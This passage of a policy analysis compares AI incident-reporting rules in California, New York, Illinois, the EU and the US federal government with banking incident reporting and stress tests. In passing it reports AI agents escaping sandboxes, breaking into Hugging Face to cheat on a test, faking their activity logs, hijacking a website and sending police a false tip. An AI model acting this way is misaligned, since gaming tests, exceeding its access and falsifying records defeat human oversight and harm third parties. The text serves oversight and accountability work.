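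The Hugging Face breach exposed a weakness in this arrangement, because SB 53 gave Cal OES no means of obtaining the agents' activity logs itself. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An independent inquiry published later that month by two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had faked parts of those logs. This is evidence of deception, but to meet the law's threshold there must also be materially increased catastrophic risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach.

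Neither Cal OES nor the European Commission appears to have published the number of reports it has received. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. A lack of reports would not show whether companies are complying, because the law covers so few events that a fully compliant company might never need to file one.

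The public cannot easily see the incident reports, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that reporting an incident to Cal OES does not disclose it to the public. Cal OES must send the governor and legislature an anonymised annual report, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. The first is due in 2027. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of a sandbox escape could identify the company, so Cal OES may have to leave out details that other developers could learn from.

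### New York and Illinois

In New York, reports will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Unlike Cal OES, which mainly prepares for and responds to emergencies, the department is used to supervising companies. That experience should help the new office question what a developer tells it, but the office will also need staff who understand how AI models and agents work. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

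Illinois law also directs reports to a state agency. The law requires yearly independent audits from 2028, which could give officials a second source of information about a developer's safety practices. However, these audits are a poor substitute for an investigation that starts while the evidence is fresh.

### The European AI Office

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers than any of the American state agencies. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models directly or through independent experts, and require developers to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

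The AI Office has more than 125 staff, according to the Commission, but they also write guidance, support European AI companies and oversee the rest of the Act. An office of that size could probably examine a few serious incidents closely, but it could not do the same for hundreds of near misses.

The Commission also influences which events developers report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It also notes that the Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, although the Act's definition does not mention such breaches. The guidelines are not binding, so a developer could challenge that reading in court. Most developers would probably rather file a report than dispute it with the body that can fine them.

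Under the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, a defined class of providers now reports directly to the AI Office instead of through national authorities, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). This should reduce delays and make it less likely that several national authorities each see only part of a problem.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. But GovAI points out that EU rules do not require an independent external investigation of any incident, nor do they require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. After an incident, the AI Office could appoint outside experts to evaluate the model, or it could accept the developer's own account.

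### The Super Intelligence Force

US federal arrangements are newer and less settled. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force declared that reporting such incidents and repairing the damage was a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. Its leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

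The task force demanded immediate disclosure, but it is doubtful that this created a legal duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* observes that established reporting regimes combine a deadline, a named authority and a penalty. The EU's data protection law, for example, gives companies 72 hours to notify a particular supervisor of a data breach and allows fines if they don't. In the task force's case, UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report, found no mention of how officials would monitor compliance or what sanctions they might impose.

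Clayton's later remarks also suggest that no binding duty exists yet. On October 17, he cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force had not discussed any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting two days earlier.

A company that did not report an incident could still face consequences under other laws. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, has pointed to existing product liability and corporate responsibility laws, MeriTalk reports. The Justice Department has also formed its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors could investigate a break-in by an agent whether or not its developer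 had a duty to report it. They would be trying to determine whether someone had broken the law, which is different from finding out why the agent misbehaved.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering and another vice chair, is responsible for designing a reporting process to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The process would cover more than the federal definition of a control incident, which excludes actions that an attacker directed.

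The task force has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability" along with cybersecurity and biosecurity. Kupor has said officials will not simply wait for companies to vouch for their own work. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, with the government still able to check compliance and pursue enforcement.

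Some of these ideas now have dates. On December 3, task force members met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have signed a White House accord on AI safety that Trump calls "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the milestones they agreed on. The table combines these with the task force's own deadline.

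| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Companies form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Companies have minimum standards for internal controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord |
| February 12, 2027 | The task force sends its recommendations to the president, counting 120 days from the adoption of its charter on October 15 |

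The December milestones do not include a process for reporting incidents to the government. An external auditor might find incidents that a company had missed or played down, but officials would learn of them only if the auditor were required to report them or the company chose to.

### Voluntary federal channels and proposed laws

Developers can already report voluntarily. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA ask them to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer describes channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

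None of the three agencies licenses or fines frontier developers, which may make companies more willing to talk to them. Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems usually aim either to help an industry learn or to hold companies responsible, and rarely do both, because companies are less candid when they could be fined. Separate systems for the two purposes avoid this problem, although a company might still worry about one agency passing its report to another.

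Hoefer argues that a large collection of reports would show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming events seldom lead to harm. Voluntary reports would show this less reliably, because the most candid developers would seem to have the worst controls.

Congress is considering more formal arrangements. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is meant to improve how the government tracks and processes AI incidents. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports, but would not give that official a budget or the power to subpoena records. Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce demand a developer's records.

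The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers, perhaps five companies, to hire independent verification organisations. An organisation that found signs of an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend a model. Officials would be warned of such a risk at a smaller frontier developer only if the developer reported it or a member of the public came forward.

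### The case for independent investigations

GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It argues that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced useful lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions.

The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research supports both parts of that argument. OpenAI gave the investigators enough access to establish that about 1,200 agents had found the message board in the package software and that 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. But the inquiry covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, so it left out the messages that staff had noticed in May and the period after the breach when OpenAI was still shutting down the models involved. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards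 had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired them.

The resulting account covers the agents' actions well but the company's much less well. OpenAI's technical report describes several warnings that its staff missed, so the company did not conceal all of its failures. But no outsider with full access has checked the report. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records and received little.

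An independent investigator with legal powers could have set its own scope. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has investigated American transport accidents since 1967. Congress wrote its duties into law and gave it the power to subpoena documents and witnesses. An aircraft's manufacturer usually takes part in an investigation, because its engineers know the aircraft best, but the board leads the investigation and determines the probable cause. The board does not impose fines or regulate airlines. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates them, so the board can also criticise that agency.

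The Cyber Safety Review Board was an attempt to do the same for cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under an executive order, with members from government and industry. In 2024, the board reported that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into its Exchange Online email service. The board had no subpoena power, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. Its report is evidence that an investigator without legal powers can still criticize a company, but only if the company cooperates.

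The board's weak legal basis also made it easy to abolish. In January 2025, the Trump administration dissolved it by memo while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a major breach of American telecommunications companies. Abolishing the NTSB would require Congress to change the law. The NTSB's members are less protected than the agency itself, because a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended the limits on a president's power to remove agency officials.

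CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency that would find the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. The agency would need to publish findings sooner than the NTSB, which often takes one or two years to finish an investigation, and then update them. In that time, a developer might have replaced the model several times. The agency would also need staff who could reconstruct the actions of thousands of AI agents, and those people are in demand at the companies they would investigate.

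Cost is another objection, since a full inquiry into every sandbox escape would be wasteful. GovAI's proposal applies only to sufficiently serious events, so its effect depends heavily on who decides which events qualify. If the developer decides, an investigation may never begin. The investigating agency could decide better if it received short reports of a wide range of events and selected some for closer study.

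### Checking that developers fix the fault

GovAI also wants governments to require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and then to check that the developers have fixed it. After the takeover of its package software on July 5, OpenAI tightened access and resumed testing within two days, but the repair did not keep its agents off the internet. A regulator might have delayed the restart by asking for evidence that the repair worked, but only if it had known about the takeover and had someone able to judge the evidence.

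The federal guidance asks developers to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work, but no federal official checks that they do. A possible middle course is to follow the example of the NTSB, which cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must, however, respond formally within 90 days to any it receives. A similar rule for AI would let developers choose another remedy but require them to explain the choice.

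Other companies with the same vulnerability must also repair it. OpenAI could fix its package software without anyone else learning that theirs was vulnerable. Arnold and Llerena therefore want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. They note that outside researchers and employees of rival companies asked many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face breach, and could do so only because the companies had disclosed it. Some technical details could not be published until the affected companies had made repairs.

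### Sharing among agencies and countries

A state agency may receive a warning that only the federal government can act on. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the expertise and resources to deal with national security threats, so the information should go to federal officials who can. SB 53 allows Cal OES to send incident reports to the federal government, the governor, the legislature and other state agencies, but it requires the office to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Those reports might contain the earliest signs of a dangerous capability, and Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of such information. But the restriction protects sensitive details about unreleased models, so a secure federal channel would be a better remedy than general access.

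Duplicate reports are a smaller problem. Cal OES can accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting standard in place of its own, so developers would not have to file twice. The federal standard would not have to require reporting to California, so the state might depend on the federal government for information it now receives directly.

AI incidents can also cross borders, since an agent in an American company's data centre can attack a server in another country. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the United States use this provision, because the AI Office may receive reports that American agencies do not.

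The Australian case suggests that sharing reports between countries could save weeks. OpenAI had recorded its agent's breach of the Medicare portal by August 12. If it had told a US agency within 72 hours, and that agency had contacted its Australian counterpart the same day, Australia would have known by August 15, nearly four weeks before OpenAI's email arrived.

Few countries seem ready for such exchanges. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study also found particularly clear gaps in how countries exchange risk information across borders. The 30% figure is a rough guide to how many countries could take part in a shared system,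 because the study combined incident reporting and near-miss sharing in one indicator. A country that had only incident reporting might have scored poorly.

### Reports from the public

Developers may not recognise an incident, or may decide that the law does not cover it. Other people can report some of these incidents. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI in September 2026 to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. The website's owner might have noticed the problem long before the press did.

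Aviation offers some evidence that extra sources of reports help. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but employees of the agency's air traffic organisation supplied another 7% and added information to a further 7% that other people had already filed. These collisions are easy to recognise, though. The Philadelphia police had no way of knowing that an AI agent had written the false tip they received, so they could not have reported it as an AI incident.

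California accepts reports from the public through the same portal that developers use. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but only permits it to review those from the public. If a website owner reported a suspicious agent, the office could ask the likely developer about it but could not compel an answer. The federal guidance recommends that developers create their own channels for reports from affected third parties. Victims could then reach the people most able to stop the agent, as long as they knew which company to contact.

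Independent databases also collect reports of AI incidents, often from the press and volunteers. Wei and Heim consider them a good first step but find that they often lack the detail needed to work out causes, and that industry and government have not committed to them. A government agency could use them to spot events that no developer had reported. It would then need the power to obtain the developer's records, a power Cal OES does not have.

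## How banks report incidents

Unlike Cal OES, bank supervisors can already obtain a firm's records and question its staff. They also have years of experience with incident reports. Banks and payment companies in the EU have had to report major incidents since 2018. In January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) extended the duty to other financial firms, including insurers, stock exchanges and crypto-asset companies. DORA covers serious failures of computer systems whatever their cause, so firms may have to report a faulty software update as well as a hack.

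### When an incident counts as "major"

Large banks have computer faults all the time, so DORA requires reports only of "major" incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets a two-part test. First, the incident must have affected a critical service, such as a system that supports an important function or an activity that requires a licence. A successful malicious break-in also satisfies this part. Second, the incident must either involve a malicious break-in that may lead to data losses, or reach the thresholds for at least two of these six criteria:

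| Criterion | Threshold (any one item is enough) |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 of them; more than 30% of the financial firms involved in the service; more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value; any client or firm whose disruption would affect the bank's business objectives or the market |
| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; a likely breach of regulatory requirements; a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business |
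| Duration | More than 24 hours in total, or more than 2 hours of downtime in systems that support critical functions |
| Geography | Effects in two or more EU member states |
| Data | Damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

Suppose a software fault stops a bank's payment service at 9 a.m. on Monday, June 8, 2026, affecting 12% of the customers who use it, and the bank restores the service at noon. The incident passes the first part of the test because payments are a supervised activity. It passes the second because it affected more than 10% of clients and lasted more than two hours. The incident is therefore major, even if it cost the bank nothing.

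If the bank had restored the service after 90 minutes, the incident would have met only the client threshold. A single news story could still have made it major, because media coverage alone meets the reputation threshold. An outage affecting 8% of customers would fall below the 10% threshold, but at a bank with two million payment customers that would be 160,000 people, above the absolute threshold of 100,000.

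A bank must also treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause, happen at least twice within six months, and together meet the test. For example, two 75-minute outages caused by the same faulty equipment might qualify. Most firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt.

### From the first notice to the final report

A firm reports a major incident in three stages. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), the initial notice is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notice. The final report is due within a month of the intermediate report or its latest update.

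In the example, suppose the bank notices the outage at 9.10 a.m., classifies it as major at 11.30 a.m. and files each report at the last permitted moment:

| Report | Due | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notice | 3.30 p.m. on Monday, June 8 | When and how the bank detected the incident, what happened, which criteria it met, and which countries it affected |
| Intermediate report | 3.30 p.m. on Thursday, June 11 | When the incident began and service recovered, which systems and business processes it affected, any techniques an attacker used, and temporary repairs |
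| Final report | Noon on Monday, July 13 | Root causes, when the bank fixed them, and costs and losses |

The one-month deadline for the final report falls on Saturday, July 11, so the bank has until noon on the next working day. Banks don't get this extension for the first two reports.

If a firm takes more than 24 hours to decide that an incident is major, it still has four hours from that decision to file. The 24-hour limit therefore shortens the deadline only for firms that make the decision between 20 and 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. A slow firm can delay its first report, much as an AI developer might by disputing when it "discovered" an incident. But the first notice must include the time of detection, so a bank's supervisor can see the delay.

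### American and British rules

American banks have a single reporting deadline and no numerical test of severity. *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), a rule from the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, requires a bank to notify its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and within 36 hours of determining that a "notification incident" has occurred. Such an incident must have actually harmed a computer system or its data. It must also have materially disrupted, or be reasonably likely to materially disrupt, services to a material portion of customers, a business line whose failure would cause the bank material losses, or operations that matter to national financial stability.

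The three-hour payment outage might not qualify. The regulators' examples include an attack that blocks access to accounts for an extended period, such as more than four hours, and a failed upgrade that causes widespread outages, for which they give no minimum duration. Banks that are unsure can ask their regulator, and the regulators generally don't expect to act against a bank that mistakenly reports an incident that doesn't qualify.

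Companies that provide certain services to banks also have a duty to report incidents. Such a company must notify each affected bank as soon as possible once it determines that an incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, those services for four hours or more. It notifies the banks rather than the regulators, and each bank then decides whether it must report the incident to its regulator. Some commenters wanted to leave these notices to contracts, but the regulators wanted a consistent duty that they could enforce.

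Britain's new incident reporting rules take effect on March 18, 2027. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) developed them with the Bank of England and its banking supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), and explains them in *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026). The rules cover incidents that disrupt a service to someone outside the firm or compromise that person's data. A firm must report an incident to the FCA if it reasonably believes the incident poses a risk of "intolerable" harm to consumers, or a risk to a firm's soundness or the market's stability or integrity.

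The FCA rejected numerical thresholds because the firms it regulates vary so much in size and type. A British bank would therefore have to judge whether the three-hour outage risked intolerable harm, given who its customers were. The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2026) suggests that a firm's formal escalation of an incident to senior management or the board is a sign that the incident has met the PRA's own threshold.

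British firms should normally report within 24 hours of determining that an incident meets a threshold, though the PRA accepts that a firm may take longer if the incident requires all its resources. Payment service providers have four hours from first detecting the incident. About 90% of FCA-regulated firms will complete only a short form with ten required questions. Larger or more important firms must also provide updates, followed by a final report, which is normally due within 30 working days of resolving the incident.

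Many of these larger firms must also tell regulators when they make or significantly change an important arrangement with a supplier, and must submit a register of these arrangements every year. The registers will show regulators which suppliers many firms depend on before one of those suppliers fails.

### Telling supervisors and telling investors

Banks send these reports to supervisors, not to the public. Separately, US securities rules require a publicly traded company to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as Weil's *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements Begin* explains. The company files the disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K.

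A company may disclose an incident more than four business days after discovering it. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a financial data vendor, notes that the company must decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay", but that this decision may still come days or weeks after discovery. The SEC can also permit a delay if the attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. If a company lacks some required information when it files, it must add that information within four business days of obtaining it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*.

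Suppose a publicly traded American bank decides at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, June 9 that a hack is a notification incident. It must notify its regulator by 10 p.m. on Wednesday. If the bank decides on Friday, June 12 that the hack is also material to investors, it has until Thursday, June 18 to tell the public. The regulator would have about a week to assess the threat and warn other banks before the attackers could read about the incident.

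A supervisor can use a rough early warning and ask questions later, but a mistaken public disclosure could move a company's share price. The SEC has received a joint petition to rescind the duty to disclose incidents on Form 8-K. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists submissions from a bank's chief executive, a manufacturers' association and consumer groups, among others.

Securities rules are a poor substitute for AI incident reporting. They cover only companies with public investors, and an AI agent could seriously harm a small organisation without materially affecting a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

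### What the first year of DORA reports contained

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm subject to DORA. More than 60% came from banks and other credit institutions. The count excludes about 15% of the incidents that firms initially reported, because their final reports had not arrived by February 5, 2026. Firms therefore probably reported close to 4,000 incidents in total.

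This is a count of affected firms rather than separate failures, so one supplier's fault that causes major incidents at 30 banks counts as 30. In February 2025, a faulty storage component stopped T2, the euro area's system for large payments between banks, for about ten hours. The outage contributed to a visible rise in the monthly figures.

Half of the incidents were caused at least partly by a system failure. External events contributed to 32%, failed processes to 19% and human error to 12%. Firms could select more than one cause. Only 10% of the incidents were cybersecurity incidents, so a reporting rule limited to attacks would not have covered most of them.

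Firms traced 29% of incidents to a failure at a third party, such as a technology supplier or another financial firm. In Britain, more than 40% of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party. The British figure covers only cyber incidents, so the two are not directly comparable. On either figure, supervisors would probably miss much of the risk if they looked only inside each bank.

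Many "major" incidents did little measurable harm. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, and about half had no reported cost or cost less than €1,000. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that firms often detected and contained incidents before they could spread. The reporting thresholds may also catch small events. For example, at a bank with 5,000 payment customers, an outage affecting 12% of them reaches 600 people. The published figures do not show how much each explanation contributes.

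The cost figures are especially unreliable. Firms left the cost field blank for 15% of incidents, and the supervisors suspect that some firms wrongly left out staff time. Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. These problems arose even though banks and payment companies had been reporting under earlier rules for years, so a new AI regulator should expect gaps and errors in its data at first.

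Firms have also complained about the reporting rules. In the consultation on DORA's criteria, many respondents said that the classification method was too complex and that reporting made incidents harder to handle, according to a memorandum published by the Council of the EU. After a separate consultation on deadlines, the supervisors allowed up to 24 more hours for the intermediate report and at least 72 more for the final one, according to a second Council memorandum.

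In the United States, most commenters supported the 36-hour rule, but four opposed it as burdensome, duplicative or a distraction from responding to incidents. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also receive AI incident reports, already required financial firms to report cybersecurity events within 72 hours. In Britain, about 43% of those who commented on the FCA's proposed thresholds disagreed with them, and some respondents feared that vague wording would lead firms to report minor incidents. The regulators narrowed the wording, reduced the number of questions and created one online portal, so a bank supervised by both the FCA and the PRA will make a single submission.

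### What AI regulators could borrow

The EU's Code of Practice for AI already requires reports in stages, as DORA does. American states could also require staged reports, and could add the time of detection to their forms with almost no effort.

DORA's treatment of break-ins would also be useful for AI. Under DORA, an intrusion can count as a major incident before anyone knows its consequences, whereas the American state laws on AI mostly require an injury or a catastrophe. A similar rule could have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. However, DORA refers to "malicious" access, and OpenAI's agents broke in to cheat on a test. Referring only to unauthorised access would avoid a dispute about whether an AI agent can act maliciously.

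DORA's rule on recurring incidents would fill another gap. Research by Gomez and colleagues, cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a way to combine related incidents that individually fall below the threshold. Anthropic's break-ins all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have had to consider them together.

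Suppliers to AI developers could have a duty like the one on suppliers to American banks. If an evaluation company discovered that a supposedly isolated test had internet access, it would have to tell the developer at once. The duty would need to cover escapes and unauthorised access, since the banking version covers only disruption to services. Regulators could use a register of important suppliers to see which developers shared an evaluation company or sandbox software, and so whom to warn after an incident.

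DORA's numerical thresholds would be harder to adapt. Banks can count affected customers and minutes of downtime, but Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police involved neither. The British approach relies more on judgement and could cover such a case, but it works best when supervisors know the firms well enough to challenge their decisions. The PRA also expects a named senior manager to have overall responsibility for a firm's reporting process.

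Internal escalation is also an imperfect guide to which incidents should be reported. It might have led to a report on the July 5 takeover of OpenAI's package software, which reached the leaders responsible for incident response, but it would have missed the June 27 alert because the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test.

The bank rules generally exclude near misses, but banks have other ways to report them. DORA lets firms voluntarily notify supervisors of significant cyber threats, and the FCA tells firms to consider raising near misses through their usual supervisory contacts. Many British firms must also disclose anything their regulator would reasonably expect to know. AI developers in California have no comparable supervisor, so an AI law there that also excluded near misses would leave officials with much less information than bank supervisors have.

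## How the resilience of banks is tested

Bank supervisors learn from incident reports, but they also test how banks would cope with events that may never happen, such as a deep recession, the loss of a data centre or a long hacking campaign. People often call all of these exercises "stress tests", although a bank can do well in one kind and badly in another. A bank with plenty of capital, for example, may still need a week to restore its payment system.

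| | Capital stress test | Operational scenario test | Threat-led penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could the bank absorb heavy losses and keep lending? | Could the bank restore a vital service in time? | Could the bank detect and stop a skilled attacker? |
| Main examples | US Federal Reserve's annual test | UK tests against impact tolerances | CBEST in the UK; TIBER-EU and DORA tests in the EU |
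| Who writes the scenario | The central bank | Usually the bank itself | Specialists who study real attackers |
| Who runs it | The central bank, using its own models | The bank | Testers, usually from outside the bank, under an authority's oversight |
| How often | Every year, or every two years for some banks | Regularly, under the bank's own testing plan | CBEST: mainly when a regulator asks; DORA: at least every three years |
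| What counts as failure | Capital falls below the legal minimum | The disruption exceeds the bank's stated limit | No pass mark |
| What follows | A larger capital requirement after a poor result | The bank must fix the weakness | A repair plan that the authorities follow up |

### Capital stress tests

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. The US minimum for the highest-quality capital is 4.5%.

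The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, ran its first stress test in 2009, when investors no longer believed what banks said about their mortgage losses. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury at the time. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he recalls that ten of the 19 institutions tested had to raise a total of $75 billion, and that nine of them found private investors within the six months allowed. He attributes much of the test's success to the government's promise to support banks that could not raise the money themselves.

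The Fed begins each test by writing a scenario for an imaginary recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Banks supply data on their loans, investments and income, and the Fed uses its own models to project each bank's losses and revenue over nine quarters. Using one set of models makes it harder for a bank to improve its result by choosing optimistic assumptions. According to the Fed's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Background* (2026), 32 banks took part in 2026, up from 22 in 2025, because some of the smaller ones take the test only every other year.

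The 32 banks would have lost nearly $708 billion in the hypothetical recession, and their combined capital ratio would have fallen from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction* (2026). Credit cards accounted for about $200 billion of the losses, HousingWire (2026) reported. No bank came within two percentage points of the minimum, according to American Banker's *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake*.

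The fall of 1.6 points was smaller than in recent years, but banks had not necessarily become safer. The Fed projected larger loan losses than in 2025, but also higher interest income, which helped to offset them. It also tested a different group of banks.

The test result matters even for a bank that stays above the minimum, because it normally determines the bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold above 4.5%. The Fed adds the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio to a year of planned dividends, and sets the buffer at that total or 2.5%, whichever is higher. Suppose a bank's ratio falls from 12% to 8.8% in the test, and its planned dividends equal 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 3.2 + 0.6 = 3.8 points, so it must hold at least 8.3%, before any surcharge for the largest global banks. If its actual ratio later drops below that level, it faces limits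 on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

Before 2020, the Fed could also block a bank's dividends because the bank had planned its capital poorly, even if it had enough capital. Banks complained that this judgement was subjective, and the Fed moved the assessment of capital planning into ordinary supervision.

The 2026 stress test results did not change any bank's capital buffer because the Fed had voted in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027, when it could use models revised after public comment. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* because he wanted the buffers to reflect the banks' most recent risks.

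### Impact tolerances and sector exercises

Because more capital will not restart a broken payment system, British regulators require banks to identify their important business services, those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the stability of the firm or the financial system. For each service, the bank sets an impact tolerance, the longest time the service may be disrupted, and can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected. The rules took effect in March 2022, and banks had until March 31, 2025, to make sure they could stay within their tolerances.

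The bank then tests itself against severe but plausible scenarios, such as corrupted data, the loss of a building or the failure of a supplier. The Bank of England's guide to its simulated attacks, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, says that clearing houses and other market infrastructure must withstand "extreme" but plausible scenarios. An operational scenario test may be a paper exercise, a simulation or a trial on live systems.

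Suppose a bank allows 24 hours to restore customer payment services and tests what would happen if an attacker corrupted its main database. Staff need three hours to confirm the damage and shut the service down, nine to rebuild the servers, and 16 to restore and check the data. The total is 28 hours, four over the limit, even though every team did its job. A clean standby copy of the data might cut the last step to eight hours and the total to 20.

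The test assumes that the disruption has happened, so the bank cannot pass by arguing that its defences make an attack unlikely. If it misses the tolerance, it must fix the weakness and record it in a self-assessment that its board approves and supervisors can inspect. But the bank chooses both the tolerance and the scenario, and could make either too easy unless supervisors challenge its choices.

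A bank that tests only itself also cannot find out how other banks would behave in the same crisis. The Bank of England, the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the industry therefore hold a simulation exercise called SIMEX roughly every two years. Participants practise sharing information and making joint decisions, and the organisers do not pass or fail individual firms. In November 2018, participants spent a day responding to an imaginary cyberattack on the financial sector. Such an exercise might reveal that several banks plan to rely on the same recovery company, or that each is waiting for another to resume payments first.

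### Simulated attacks on live systems

In a threat-led penetration test, skilled testers try to break into a bank using the methods of attackers who might really target it. The Bank of England and its fellow regulators have run such tests under the name CBEST since 2014. A regulator can request one as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a bank can volunteer. The test has four phases:

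- **Initiation.** The bank agrees with the regulator which services and systems to include. It hires two independent companies with CBEST accreditation, one for intelligence and one for the attack.
- **Threat intelligence.** The first company studies who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it. It turns this research into attack scenarios.
- **Penetration testing.** The second company carries out the scenarios against the bank's systems and assesses how well staff detect and respond to them.
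- **Closure.** The bank completes a plan for repairing the weaknesses, and the regulator supervises the repairs.

Only a small control group of senior people at the bank knows about the test. The group manages the risk of a real disruption, and it must tell the regulator immediately if it suspects that anyone else at the bank has found out. Everyone else should then respond as they would to a real intruder, so the testers can see whether an analyst raises the alarm and whether anyone acts on it. Staff could easily do both if they knew about the test.

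The EU has a similar system. The European Central Bank and national central banks published a common framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and DORA later made this kind of test compulsory for firms that authorities select. Article 26 of DORA (*Chapter IV*) requires a test on live production systems at least every three years, though an authority can ask a firm to test more or less often. The detailed rules, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, follow TIBER-EU's method and structure.

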